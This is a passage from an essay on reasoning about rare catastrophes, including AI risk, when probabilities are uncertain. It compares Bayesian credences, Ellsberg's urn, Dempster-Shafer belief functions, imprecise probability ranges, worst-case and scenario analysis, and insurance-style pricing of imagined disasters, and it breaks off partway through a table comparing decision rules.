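Dupuy may be right about what moves people to act, but his proposal doesn't help them choose between dangers. A town council that regarded both a flood and an epidemic as fated would still have to decide how to divide its budget between them.

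### How to lose whatever happens

The usual reply to all these critics comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote it in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed it independently. De Finetti agreed that a unique event has no probability of its own, but he thought the same was true of a coin toss. In his view, every probability is a credence, and a person's credences need only be consistent with one another.

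If your credences in the candidates don't add up to 100%, bets like those at Lloyd's can guarantee you a loss. Suppose your credences were 60% for Wilson, 30% for Taft and 20% for Roosevelt. You would think £60 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if Wilson wins, and £30 and £20 fair prices for tickets on the others. If you bought all three, you would pay £110 and get back at most £100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If your credences added up to only 90%, a bookmaker could buy the three tickets from you for £90, and you would have to pay out £100 when one of the three won.

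Some inconsistencies are harder to notice. In an example from *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), Joachim is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He would therefore pay £60 for a bet that pays £100 if she is both, and would sell a bet that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist for £30. The two trades leave him £30 down before he learns anything about Sarah.

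| What Sarah is | Joachim wins | Joachim pays out | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysicist and activist | £100 | £100 | −£30 |
| Astrophysicist only | £0 | £100 | −£130 |
| Not an astrophysicist | £0 | £0 | −£30 |

A forecaster who thought extinction from an engineered virus more likely than extinction from any cause would be making the same mistake.

Masrani points out in *The Credence Assumption* (2021) that this argument assumes every belief has a number. He doesn't accept that assumption, and the argument doesn't prove it. But the statistician Leonard Savage avoided it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by starting from preferences. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she had exactly one set of probabilities and maximised expected value.

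A person's choices between bets can reveal the probability she gives an event. Suppose a woman can choose to win a prize either if there is a coup in a certain country next year or if she draws a red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls. She will choose the coup if none of the balls are red and the urn if they all are. If the number of red balls is increased one at a time and she switches to the urn at 40, her probability for the coup is about 4%, even if she has never thought of it as a number. This is awkward for people like Masrani, who refuse to give numbers but do make comparisons, because someone could work out their numbers from enough comparisons.

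To avoid this, he would have to refuse some of the comparisons. Savage's conditions rule that out, because they require a person to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. But suppose the woman chooses the coup when there are fewer than 20 red balls and the urn when there are more than 60, but can't say which she prefers in between. If she were indifferent at 40, one more red ball would make her choose the urn, yet at 41 she still can't say. Her preferences are incomplete, much as Keynes's walker has no view on whether rain is more likely than not.

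A bookmaker can't make her lose on a bet that she refuses to buy or sell, but he could try a series of swaps. If she has the urn ticket with 50 red balls, she might exchange it for the coup ticket, since she doesn't prefer either, and then exchange that for an urn ticket with 40 red balls. Her chance of winning would have fallen from 5% to 4%. She can easily prevent this by remembering which tickets she has given up and refusing any swap that would leave her with a worse one. So incomplete preferences needn't lead to a sure loss, although they require some care.

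### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, described choices that break Savage's rules in a different way. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball, and you choose between these bets:

| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | £100 if red | £100 if black |
| Second | £100 if red or yellow | £100 if black or yellow |

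Many people choose red in the first case, and black or yellow in the second. They like to know their chances, which are one third for red and two thirds for black or yellow. But no single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that

P(red) > P(black)

and the second implies that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first choice.

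Knight had discussed a similar urn and thought that a man who knew only that it contained red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg's subjects show that people don't have to, and many of them kept their choices after he explained the contradiction. He reported that Savage, when last tested, was among those who did.

These choices seem to expose people to a sure loss. Suppose a woman with the usual preferences has one ticket on black and another on red or yellow. A dealer offers to swap the first for a ticket on red and the second for a ticket on black or yellow, charging £1 for each swap. Considered separately, both swaps appeal to her. But the two tickets she holds are certain to pay £100 between them whether or not she swaps, so accepting both offers leaves her £2 worse off.

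She will make this mistake only if she considers each ticket separately. If she considers both together, she will refuse the first exchange, because it would replace a certain £100 with one ticket on red and one on red-or-yellow, which together would be worth only £67 on average if the urn contained no yellow balls. So she can prefer known chances without letting the dealer exploit her.

Savage's defenders also argue that a yellow ball shouldn't affect your choice, because in each row it gives the same result whichever option you take. Critics reply that yellow does matter, because including it turns an unknown chance into a known one. I don't think either side can settle this without relying on intuitions about the urn, and many sensible people still find Ellsberg's choices appealing. Imprecise probabilities can represent these choices by allowing P(black) to be anything from 0 to two thirds.

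A government might face a similar choice between a telescope that would reduce asteroid risk by a known amount and an AI policy that experts guess would reduce risk by the same amount. Preferring the telescope because its effect is known isn't necessarily inconsistent in a way that guarantees a loss.

### Numbers for events that happen once

Some people accept probabilities for coins and elections but consider them misleading for unique events, because giving a number seems to imply knowledge that the forecaster doesn't have. The blogger Scott Alexander answers them in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Like Hickman, he regards numbers as a more precise version of words such as "unlikely". He adds that a probability isn't meant to show how much the forecaster knows. For example, someone who knows a coin is fair should give heads a 50% probability, and so should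 someone who knows it is biased but has no idea which way.

The difference appears when you get new evidence. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favoured side 75% of the time. If the first toss is heads, your probability of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 62.5%, but for the fair coin it stays at 50%. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% can likewise say how easily new evidence would change it, and the number is more useful if she does.

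Alexander seems right that uniqueness alone doesn't make a probability meaningless. Every war and election is unique, but good forecasters can show that about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance happen. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* accepts this for forecasts of ceasefires, but makes the same objection as Narayanan and Kapoor, that a good record on such events doesn't help us judge a p(doom). This objection is close to Knight's original point.

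Someone can accept Bayesian reasoning and still agree with much of this view. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* supports quantifying uncertainty in general, but argues that a p(doom) of 15% is a different sort of probability from an engineer's estimate of the chance that a bridge will collapse. The coherence argument can't remove that difference, because it applies to both numbers in the same way. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* adds that the mathematics behind such arguments can be interpreted in several ways, so exactly what it requires of us is debatable.

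The sceptics who gave AI catastrophe a probability of 0.12% and the worried experts who gave it 20% can each be consistent. If such bets could pay out, a dealer could buy a ticket worth £100 in a catastrophe from a sceptic for 12 pence, sell an identical one to a worried expert for £20, and make £19.88 whatever happened. But he couldn't guarantee a profit by trading with only one of them, and he couldn't infer from his profit which of them had the better estimate.

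Keynes made much the same point when he reviewed Ramsey's work in 1931. He accepted that the rules of probability are rules for keeping our beliefs consistent, but he didn't think Ramsey had explained what makes one degree of belief more rational than another.

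## Belief, plausibility and ranges of probability

In Dempster-Shafer theory, a number represents how strongly the evidence supports a claim, which is close to what Keynes meant by probability. The numbers for and against the claim can add up to less than 1. The statistician Arthur Dempster published the basic mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends the theory for AI risk because our uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness.

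### A die with three hidden faces

In Lohn's main example, you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your Belief in a star is 1/6. At least two faces are blank, so your Belief in a blank is 2/6, and the Plausibility of a star is one minus that, or 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three faces you haven't seen. If asked for the probability of a star, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has one.

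In the full theory, an analyst distributes weights, called masses, over *sets* of outcomes. The masses add up to 1. For any claim A,

Bel(A) = total mass of the sets that lie entirely within A

Pl(A) = total mass of the sets that overlap A = 1 − Bel(not A)

*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes a system failure that one of three components may have caused. An expert on component A gives a probability of 0.3 that A was the cause but knows nothing about B and C. A traditional analyst might give B and C 0.35 each, which is oddly precise given the expert's ignorance about both. With Dempster-Shafer theory, the analyst can assign the remaining 0.7 to "B or C" without dividing it. B then has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 0.7.

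If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, Lohn writes the three masses as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty in catastrophe, certainty in no catastrophe, and ignorance. The Belief in catastrophe is C and its Plausibility is C + I. For the die, where a star takes the place of catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

The theory is most natural when the evidence concerns a source's reliability. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The Belief in his guilt is 0.8, but the Belief in his innocence is 0, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man. Then a second witness, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one murderer, the witnesses can't both be reliable, which rules out a combination with a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The remaining weights are 0.2 that only the first witness is reliable, 0.15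 that only the second is, and 0.05 that neither is. Dividing each by 0.4, so that they add up to 1 again, gives a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, with 0.125 left as ignorance.

### Two experts at 15% and 20%

That calculation uses Dempster's rule, which multiplies the masses from two independent sources, discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. Lohn applies it to two imaginary experts with the triplets [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Neither expert admits any ignorance, so there are only four products:

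| Expert A | Expert B | Product | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.03 | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | None, 0.8 | 0.12 | Conflict |
| None, 0.85 | Catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.17 | Conflict |
| None, 0.85 | None, 0.8 | 0.68 | No catastrophe |

The total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.71, so the Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71 ≈ 0.042. The Plausibility is also 0.042, because no ignorance remains. An alternative by the computer scientist Ron Yager counts the conflict as ignorance. The triplet is then [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

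The results vary even more if the analyst interprets the experts differently. If an expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, the other 85% may represent ignorance rather than belief that no catastrophe will happen. If the analyst also considers the experts only 30% reliable, she multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance. If both experts have read the same articles, their evidence isn't independent. For that case, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which, with equal weights and no ignorance, is the geometric mean of odds that Bates used.

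| What the analyst assumes about the 15% and 20% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The same | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, but experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, but experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| 30% reliable, with shared evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

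Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Lohn explains that both experts are independently providing evidence *against* a catastrophe, which is true if they started from even odds. But suppose both had started at 1%, and separate evidence had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%. Bayes' rule would multiply the starting odds by the factors by which each expert's odds rose, giving a combined probability of 81%. An analyst who applies Dempster's rule to ordinary probability estimates therefore makes the strong assumption that the experts started from even odds.

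### From a triplet back to a probability

Lohn suggests that some disagreements about p(doom) may come from the word "probability". The brief converts a triplet into a probability with the formula C/(C + N), which ignores I. For the die this gives 1/3. Lohn then shows that the sceptics' 0.001 and the worried experts' 0.25 in the adversarial collaboration could both come from the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence *against* a catastrophe and about how much they don't know.

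This is one of several conversion formulas. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) describes a method by Philippe Smets that splits ignorance equally between the outcomes, on the principle that outcomes should be treated as equally likely if there is no reason to favour one. *The intersection probability* (2022) lists another, the relative plausibility, which divides each outcome's Plausibility by the sum of the Plausibilities of all outcomes.

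| Formula | Die | Sceptics' triplet | Worried experts' triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/(C + N) | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Ignorance split equally | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Relative plausibility | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 250 under the first formula, but by a factor of two or less under the other two. So the claim that equal Beliefs could underlie such different probabilities depends on which formula is used.

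C/(C + N) makes sense for the die if the faces you have seen are representative of the others. It is harder to defend when someone is 99.8% ignorant, because the probability then depends entirely on the other 0.2%. If the worried experts found enough new evidence to raise C from 0.0005 to 0.0015, their probability would double to 0.5. Lohn also says ignorance works like a uniform prior of 0.5, but someone who started at 0.5 and had learned almost nothing would still be near 0.5, as in the last two rows.

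Splitting ignorance equally has its own problem, because the answer depends on how you list the outcomes. If you divide "catastrophe" into extinction and permanent dictatorship, catastrophe gets two thirds of the ignorance instead of half, and the worried experts' 0.50 becomes 0.67.

Lohn offers the matching Beliefs only as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the two groups' arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed. The brief recommends asking experts two more questions, how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't. This takes little effort and would show whether "20%" means [0.2, 0.8, 0] or [0.2, 0, 0.8], which nobody can tell from the estimates already published.

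### The diagnosis neither doctor believed

Sentz and Ferson recount the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made in a review of Shafer's book. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also gives a 1% chance of a tumour. The two diagnoses agree only on a tumour, and the product of those probabilities is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations and scales this product up to 1. The result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

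The same could happen with estimates of AI risk. If one expert were 99% sure that AI will remain a harmless tool, another were 99% sure that it will seize power suddenly, and both gave 1% to a gradual loss of control, the rule would assign 100% to a gradual loss of control.

Shafer replied that the answer is correct if both doctors are perfectly reliable, since each has ruled out the other's main diagnosis. In *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, Cohen (2013, written in the 1980s) notes that Bayes' rule gives the same result if we treat the doctors' numbers as likelihoods. Shafer's remedy is to allow for some unreliability before combining the numbers. Cohen tries this with the same numbers for two analysts identifying an object, one from photographs and the other from intelligence reports. If we discount the first source by 1% and the second by 2%, the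 Belief in the shared unlikely answer falls from 100% to 1.3%, while the first source's favourite gets 66% and the second's gets 32%.

This looks more sensible, but Cohen finds it disturbing that such small discounts change the answer so much. With discounts of 29% and 30%, the two favourites get 42% and 40%. Shafer's theory also requires the analyst to set the discounts as if she didn't know what the sources had said, even though a contradiction between them is a good reason to trust them less.

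Zadeh and Ralescu's *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013), also from the 1980s, goes further and argues that some evidence shouldn't be combined at all. In its model, two sources are combinable only if they could both be right about every case. Lohn's two fully certain experts fail this test. Out of a hundred possible worlds, one expects catastrophe in 15 and the other in 20, so they must contradict each other in at least five. Yen's *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) answers with a different model, in which the objection doesn't apply to Dempster's rule.

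Others blame the way Zadeh set up the problem. The R package dst's *Zadeh Example* assumes only that at least one of the doctors is right. Belief in "meningitis or concussion" is then 98%, and the Plausibility of a tumour is 2%. This seems the best answer for the patient, but it depends on someone noticing the conflict and choosing a suitable assumption. Yager's rule avoids the false certainty but leaves 99.99% of the mass as ignorance, so all three diagnoses are almost completely plausible.

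*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) attributes the paradox to the scaling step in Dempster's rule and favors possibility theory, which Zadeh introduced in 1978. In this theory, every outcome gets a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, and the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two degrees instead of their sum. An analyst who knows nothing can give both catastrophe and no catastrophe a possibility of 1. These degrees convey how surprising an outcome would be, but the analyst needs another rule to compare a possible benefit with a possible disaster.

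### What Belief measures

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl (1990) interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence is enough to *prove* a claim, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. For example, a technician with a broken circuit wants to know the probability that a component is faulty, not the probability that she could prove it.

Pearl uses an example to show how acting on Belief can go wrong. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will toss a coin to guess which. If he is right, Mary will pay Paul $1,000. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief that he will win is 0, because neither result of the toss proves that Peter has guessed correctly. If Mary tells Paul what is in the sandwich, his Belief rises to 1/2 whether she says ham or turkey, because one result of the toss would now prove that Peter is right. Someone who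 acted on Belief might therefore pay to find out what is in the sandwich, although the answer couldn't affect the chance of winning.

Dempster-Shafer theory can also give poor results with conditional estimates. Suppose you are 90% sure that people will keep control of AI if governments sign a treaty, and 70% sure if they don't. If you don't know whether they will sign, you should still be at least 70% sure that people will keep control. Pearl shows that the usual way to express these estimates as rules in the theory gives a Belief of 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, because proving that people will keep control requires both rules to hold. This matters for existential risk because many estimates of it are conditional on what people do.

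Pearl did concede that belief functions offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", and Lohn quotes him in the theory's defence. But Pearl added that the available methods for turning this evidence into decisions can't use that richness, and that simpler methods compete well with them. He thought the theory might be most useful for interpreting what people say. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" usually wants to make the listener more confident, even if the listener started at 50%. In Dempster-Shafer terms, the remark is [0.2, 0, 0.8]. A listener who started at 1% would move to about 1.25% if they interpreted the remark this way, but to 20% if they adopted it as a probability.

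Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should distrust experts' judgements of evidence as much as their probabilities. Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have less practice with them, though they may be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether a claim is true. Another important shortcoming, in Lohn's view, is that different combination rules can give such varied and strange results. The brief mainly aims to improve how people think and talk about risk, and Lohn leaves open the possibility that probability will turn out to be the best tool.

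Lohn expects that our ignorance about AI will produce alarmingly high Plausibilities, which may motivate stronger policies. But a danger that nobody has investigated has a Plausibility of 1, so a high figure may only mean that nobody has looked for evidence against the danger. Anyone who gives the triplet [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] also commits to almost nothing, and so is hard to hold to account.

### Forming a range

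Imprecise probabilities represent ignorance as a range. For the die, you could consider every possible number of stars on the hidden faces, which gives a probability range from 1/6 to 4/6. The lower and upper ends of this range are also the Belief and the Plausibility, which Sentz and Ferson treat as bounds on a probability. Lohn warns that the two may no longer be correct bounds after an analyst has combined conflicting evidence.

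An analyst of existential risk can form a probability range that includes the estimate of every expert she finds credible. She can also multiply ranges along a causal chain. If the first step has a probability of 20 to 50%, and the second has a probability of 10 to 40% given the first, the probability of both is 2 to 20%.

Ranges are especially useful when nobody knows how events are connected. Suppose that two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 1% of the time. But they might never fail together, or they might always do so, so an analyst who knows nothing about the connection should give the probability that both fail as a range of 0 to 10%. This would have been a more cautious way to treat the safeguards in Fouchier's laboratory. Pearl gives an argument, for two events with a probability of one half, which also shows that no belief function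 can represent what this analyst knows. Belief functions and ranges of probability therefore aren't interchangeable.

A probability box extends the idea to quantities such as death tolls. An ordinary distribution gives one probability that the toll will exceed any particular number, while a box gives a lowest and a highest probability, and the true curve may run anywhere between them. If the tail exponent for the invented disasters that kill at least 1,000 people is between 1 and 2, the chance that a disaster kills more than 100,000 people is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. For more than 10 million, it is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. The ratio between the bounds therefore grows from 100 at the lower toll to 10,000 at the higher one.

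Lohn complains that analysts who use a probability distribution often have to assume a shape, such as a bell curve, that they can't justify. With a box, they don't have to choose a single curve, but they still have to choose the bounds. The box above would be too narrow, for example, if the exponent could be 0.9.

### When evidence doesn't narrow the range

To update a range, the analyst applies Bayes' rule to every probability in it. Suppose she starts with 1 to 30%, and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The new range is 9 to 81%, which is much wider in percentage points, although every probability has risen. The odds at the top of the range stay about 42 times the odds at the bottom however much evidence she gets, as long as she knows how strongly it favors one outcome over the other. The range becomes narrow only when the evidence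 is strong enough to push both ends close to 0% or 100%. Evidence 10,000 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming would give 99.0 to 99.98%.

An analyst who starts with every probability between 0 and 100% can never learn anything. Evidence that multiplies the odds by a thousand raises a prior of one in a billion to one in a million, but it also raises one in a trillion to one in a billion, and the range contains smaller priors still. At the other end, some priors are so close to 100% that strong evidence against a catastrophe barely lowers them. The range therefore remains 0 to 100%, a problem that philosophers call belief inertia. The analyst can avoid it by excluding extreme priors, but a lower limit of 1% may be as hard to justify as a single estimate. Dempster-Shafer theory handles this better, because an analyst who starts from total ignorance, [0, 0, 1], and receives evidence worth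 [0.2, 0.1, 0.7] adopts the second triplet.

Evidence can turn a precise probability into a range. In a puzzle that Pearl discusses, one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. The jailer tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. If he would always name the second in that case, the first prisoner's probability of guilt rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If he would never name the second, it falls to 0. The probability therefore becomes a range from 0 to 1/2, as it would have if the jailer had named the third prisoner. A reassuring safety report from an AI company might have a similar effect on readers who don't know how the company decides which results to publish.

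Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 whichever prisoner the jailer names. Pearl considers this worse, because it suggests precise knowledge of the jailer's habits that nobody has. But he finds that the ranges from ordinary updating are often too broad to be very informative, though they show where more knowledge is needed.

### Ranges that don't settle the choice

A range of probabilities settles a decision only if the same option is best at every probability in it. The hypothetical $100 billion rule, for example, is worth the money only if the chance of the disaster it guards against is above 0.5%. A government that accepts the whole range from the sceptics' 0.12% to the worried experts' 20% therefore can't say whether the rule is better than doing nothing. It could if the range were 1% to 20%, because the rule would be worth the money throughout.

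This indecision is arguably honest, and it identifies a useful research question, which is whether the chance is above or below that threshold. But the government still has to either adopt the rule or not while the research goes on. It could use the middle of the range, but then it would again be relying on a single probability, one no better justified than the estimates at either end. Or it could add a decision rule about how cautious to be, which the range doesn't supply. People who prefer the known chance in Ellsberg's urn example are adding such a rule.

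### Risk as uncertainty

Lohn quotes Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, as saying that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk" and that uncertainty should replace it. Aven defines the risk of an activity as its possible consequences and our uncertainty about them. A probability is then one way to describe that uncertainty, and the analyst should also say how strong the knowledge behind the probability is.

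He argues that the number alone can mislead. Suppose a chemical plant and a new technology each have an estimated 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The first estimate comes from the records of thousands of similar plants, and the second is a guess based on assumptions that may be wrong. If risk is probability multiplied by consequences, the two risks are equal. A minister who sees only the result won't learn that the second estimate could easily be far off, or that the disaster might take a form nobody considered.

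A Bayesian can reply that credences already measure uncertainty, and that weak knowledge affects the calculation when it matters. In the example, suppose the plant's chance of disaster is known to be 10%, while the technology's is equally likely to be 0 or 20%. A precaution that costs $15 billion would prevent either disaster. Without further information, it isn't worth buying in either case, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. But suppose a test could reveal the technology's true chance. If it were 20%, the government would spend $15 billion to avoid an expected loss of $20 billion, and if it were 0, the government would spend nothing. These results are equally likely, so the test would cut the government's expected cost from $10 billion to $7.5 billion. It would therefore be worth up to $2.5 billion for the technology, but nothing for the plant, whose chance is already known.

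This is a good answer to the claim that probabilities can't distinguish solid knowledge from a guess. It also gives the minister a way to act on the difference, which Aven's definition doesn't. But it requires a probability for each value the test might reveal. If calling those values "equally likely" is also a guess, the $2.5 billion is no better founded than the original 10%, and Aven would want the minister to know that too.

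## Scenarios, worst cases and precaution

A minister could also receive a risk report that describes what might happen and how, without giving probabilities. She would still have to choose a policy. Some theorists propose rules for deciding without probabilities, such as choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Others test each policy against a wide range of possible futures.

### Asking what would happen

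The sociologist Lee Clarke thinks governments should do more worst-case thinking. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he contrasts asking how likely a disaster is with asking what would happen if it occurred. Air passengers know that a crash is very unlikely, but they also know what would follow if the plane got into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. Clarke considers it reasonable to worry about both the likelihood and the consequences.

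People can often describe the consequences of a disaster in useful detail without knowing how likely it is. Before Hurricane Katrina, Clarke outlined a disaster in which New Orleans flooded. Engineers already knew how to prevent the flooding, he says, and social scientists knew how many people would stay behind and what they would need. He also points out that undertakers would be as critical as power stations in a severe flu epidemic. Officials who think this way learn what could happen and what to prepare, but not how much to spend on each preparation.

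Clarke's later article *Possibilistic thinking* presents worst-case thinking as a complement to probability. One of his examples shows why it can't be a replacement. He describes buying life insurance as a bet that you will die today, which is unlikely but not irrational to bet on. But whether the bet is sensible depends on its price. If a year's cover cost half the payout, most people would be foolish to buy it, however bad the worst case, because they are unlikely to die that year.

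The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), criticises people who drop the probabilities. He says they can't wait for proof of a threat, so they "act as if the gun is about to go off", which can cause dangerous escalation. For example, a government that imagined its rival was about to gain a decisive AI weapon might start a war to prevent it.

### Which catastrophes count as possible

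Anyone can imagine a disaster, so worst-case thinking needs some limit. The philosopher Gregor Betz sorts imagined outcomes by whether scientists have shown them to be consistent with current knowledge, shown them to contradict it, or shown neither.

In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016), Betz warns against treating outcomes as impossible when nobody has ruled them out. In 2001, the UN's climate panel took its range for future sea-level rise entirely from climate models that didn't represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. Nobody had ruled out a larger rise, but the range left it out. Betz finds a similar mistake in the safety case for the LHC. Ellis and colleagues argued that no consistent physical theory allows a dangerous black hole, but a theory that nobody has thought of yet might.

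In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), Betz prefers a range that includes everything scientists haven't ruled out, though he admits this approach also has limits. The philosopher Joel Katzav thinks such a range would be too wide to use. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), he gives the example of a six-year-old who can't rule out that a neighbour of the same age has hacked into an offline computer game. The child's ignorance is no reason to plan for this possibility. Katzav would count an outcome as possible only if circumstances and mechanisms similar to known ones could bring it about.

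A pandemic from an engineered virus passes this test easily, because laboratory infections and pandemics both happen. Extinction caused by AI is harder to classify, because researchers understand some of the steps but have no model of future AI systems as good as even a crude climate model.

Scientists can also rank possibilities by degree, but this may bring probabilities back in. Le Cozannet and colleagues gave a sea-level rise of more than 0.98 metres by 2100 a degree of possibility of at most 0.34, which they interpreted as the highest probability such a rise could have. Katzav objects that their method still has to rely on the same uncertain probabilities. In *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, Corey Dethier questions whether scientists should give up probabilities at all. He argues that climate models provide evidence about probabilities in at least some cases,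 and that working with possibilities makes it harder to correct the models' biases.

A decision-maker who follows Betz gets lists of the outcomes that scientists have shown to be possible, the outcomes they have ruled out, and the questions that remain open. She may be tempted to choose the most convenient outcome. For example, in 2015 an auditor estimated that dismantling Germany's nuclear power stations would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros, and the economics minister announced that the 38.3 billion the energy companies had set aside was enough.

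### Paths and barriers

In a failure-mode analysis, engineers list the ways a system can fail, and usually score each one for how often it occurs and how easily people would detect it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, uses the idea without the scores and gives no probability of extinction. It describes how an AI failure could develop into an existential catastrophe:

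1. AI starts a dangerous process, because a system pursues the wrong goal, someone misuses it, an organisation makes mistakes, or competitors deploy it too hastily.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People try to stop them and fail.
5. A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows.
6. People can't preserve or rebuild what they need for a viable future.

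In a gradual disempowerment scenario, people would hand over more and more decisions to AI, lose real influence, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it.

The Sienickis insist that each step needs its own evidence. A financial collapse or a regional war wouldn't kill everyone, because people live in many places and in different circumstances. An impressive test score doesn't show that an AI system could complete every step. Carlsmith also divides the danger into steps, using six premises, but he multiplies their probabilities to get an estimate.

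A decision-maker can use scenarios to find where a safeguard could block a path to catastrophe. Some conclusions don't require numbers. For example, food stores could help people survive many kinds of catastrophe but would do nothing against gradual disempowerment. But she can't determine from the scenarios whether to spend more on food stores or on controlling AI.

The Sienickis use mathematical notation to define a "capability-control gap" as the consequential capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to understand and restrain it. As they acknowledge, neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula describes the problem but can't be used to calculate the gap. They also acknowledge that a widening gap wouldn't by itself show that a catastrophe is coming.

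### A car bomb in Atlanta

American insurers have to estimate their losses from disasters that have never happened. For a 2024 survey, the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked them to do this for a hypothetical car bomb that spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

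Carpenter and colleagues cite this exercise as a precedent for "dark speculation", their proposal that one team imagine AI disasters and underwriters price them. The teams repeat the process, gradually pricing events that nobody had previously imagined. They should also stay independent of each other, which presumably stops the first team from judging how likely its own scenarios are.

Suppose that AI causes two accidents a year, each costing $1 billion on average. (These numbers are invented.) From the record alone, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. Then the writers describe an attack on the power grid, which the underwriters estimate would happen once in 200 years and cost $1 trillion. This adds $5 billion a year, so someone who looked only at the record would miss most of the expected loss. But if the underwriters had estimated once in 2,000 years, the attack would have added only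 $0.5 billion a year.

The weakness of the Atlanta exercise is that it covered losses but not the probability of an attack. Details such as the street corner help an insurer estimate the damage, but each added detail makes the scenario less likely. The underwriters would need the probability of any similar attack on any city.

Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to reduce both complacency and excessive pessimism. It seems good for discovering dangers, and underwriters may have relevant records for some of the smaller ones. For human extinction, underwriters would have no better evidence than the forecasters who disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred. A decision-maker would still get probabilities, with a clearer description of what they refer to.

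### Three rules, three answers

Suppose scientists have altered a microbe so that it digests plastic waste. A ministry can allow its use anywhere, allow it only in sealed facilities, or ban it. The microbe might be harmless, or it might spread and attack plastics that people need. The table gives invented payoffs in billions of dollars.

| Option | Harmless | Harmful | Expected value at a 5% chance of harm | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
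|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use anywhere | 100 | −400 | **75** | −400 | 400 |
| Sealed plants only | 60 | −80 | 53 | −80 | **80** |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 100 |

If the ministry thinks there is a 5% chance of harm and maximises expected value, it will allow the microbe anywhere. Under maximin, it compares only the worst payoff of each option and chooses the ban.

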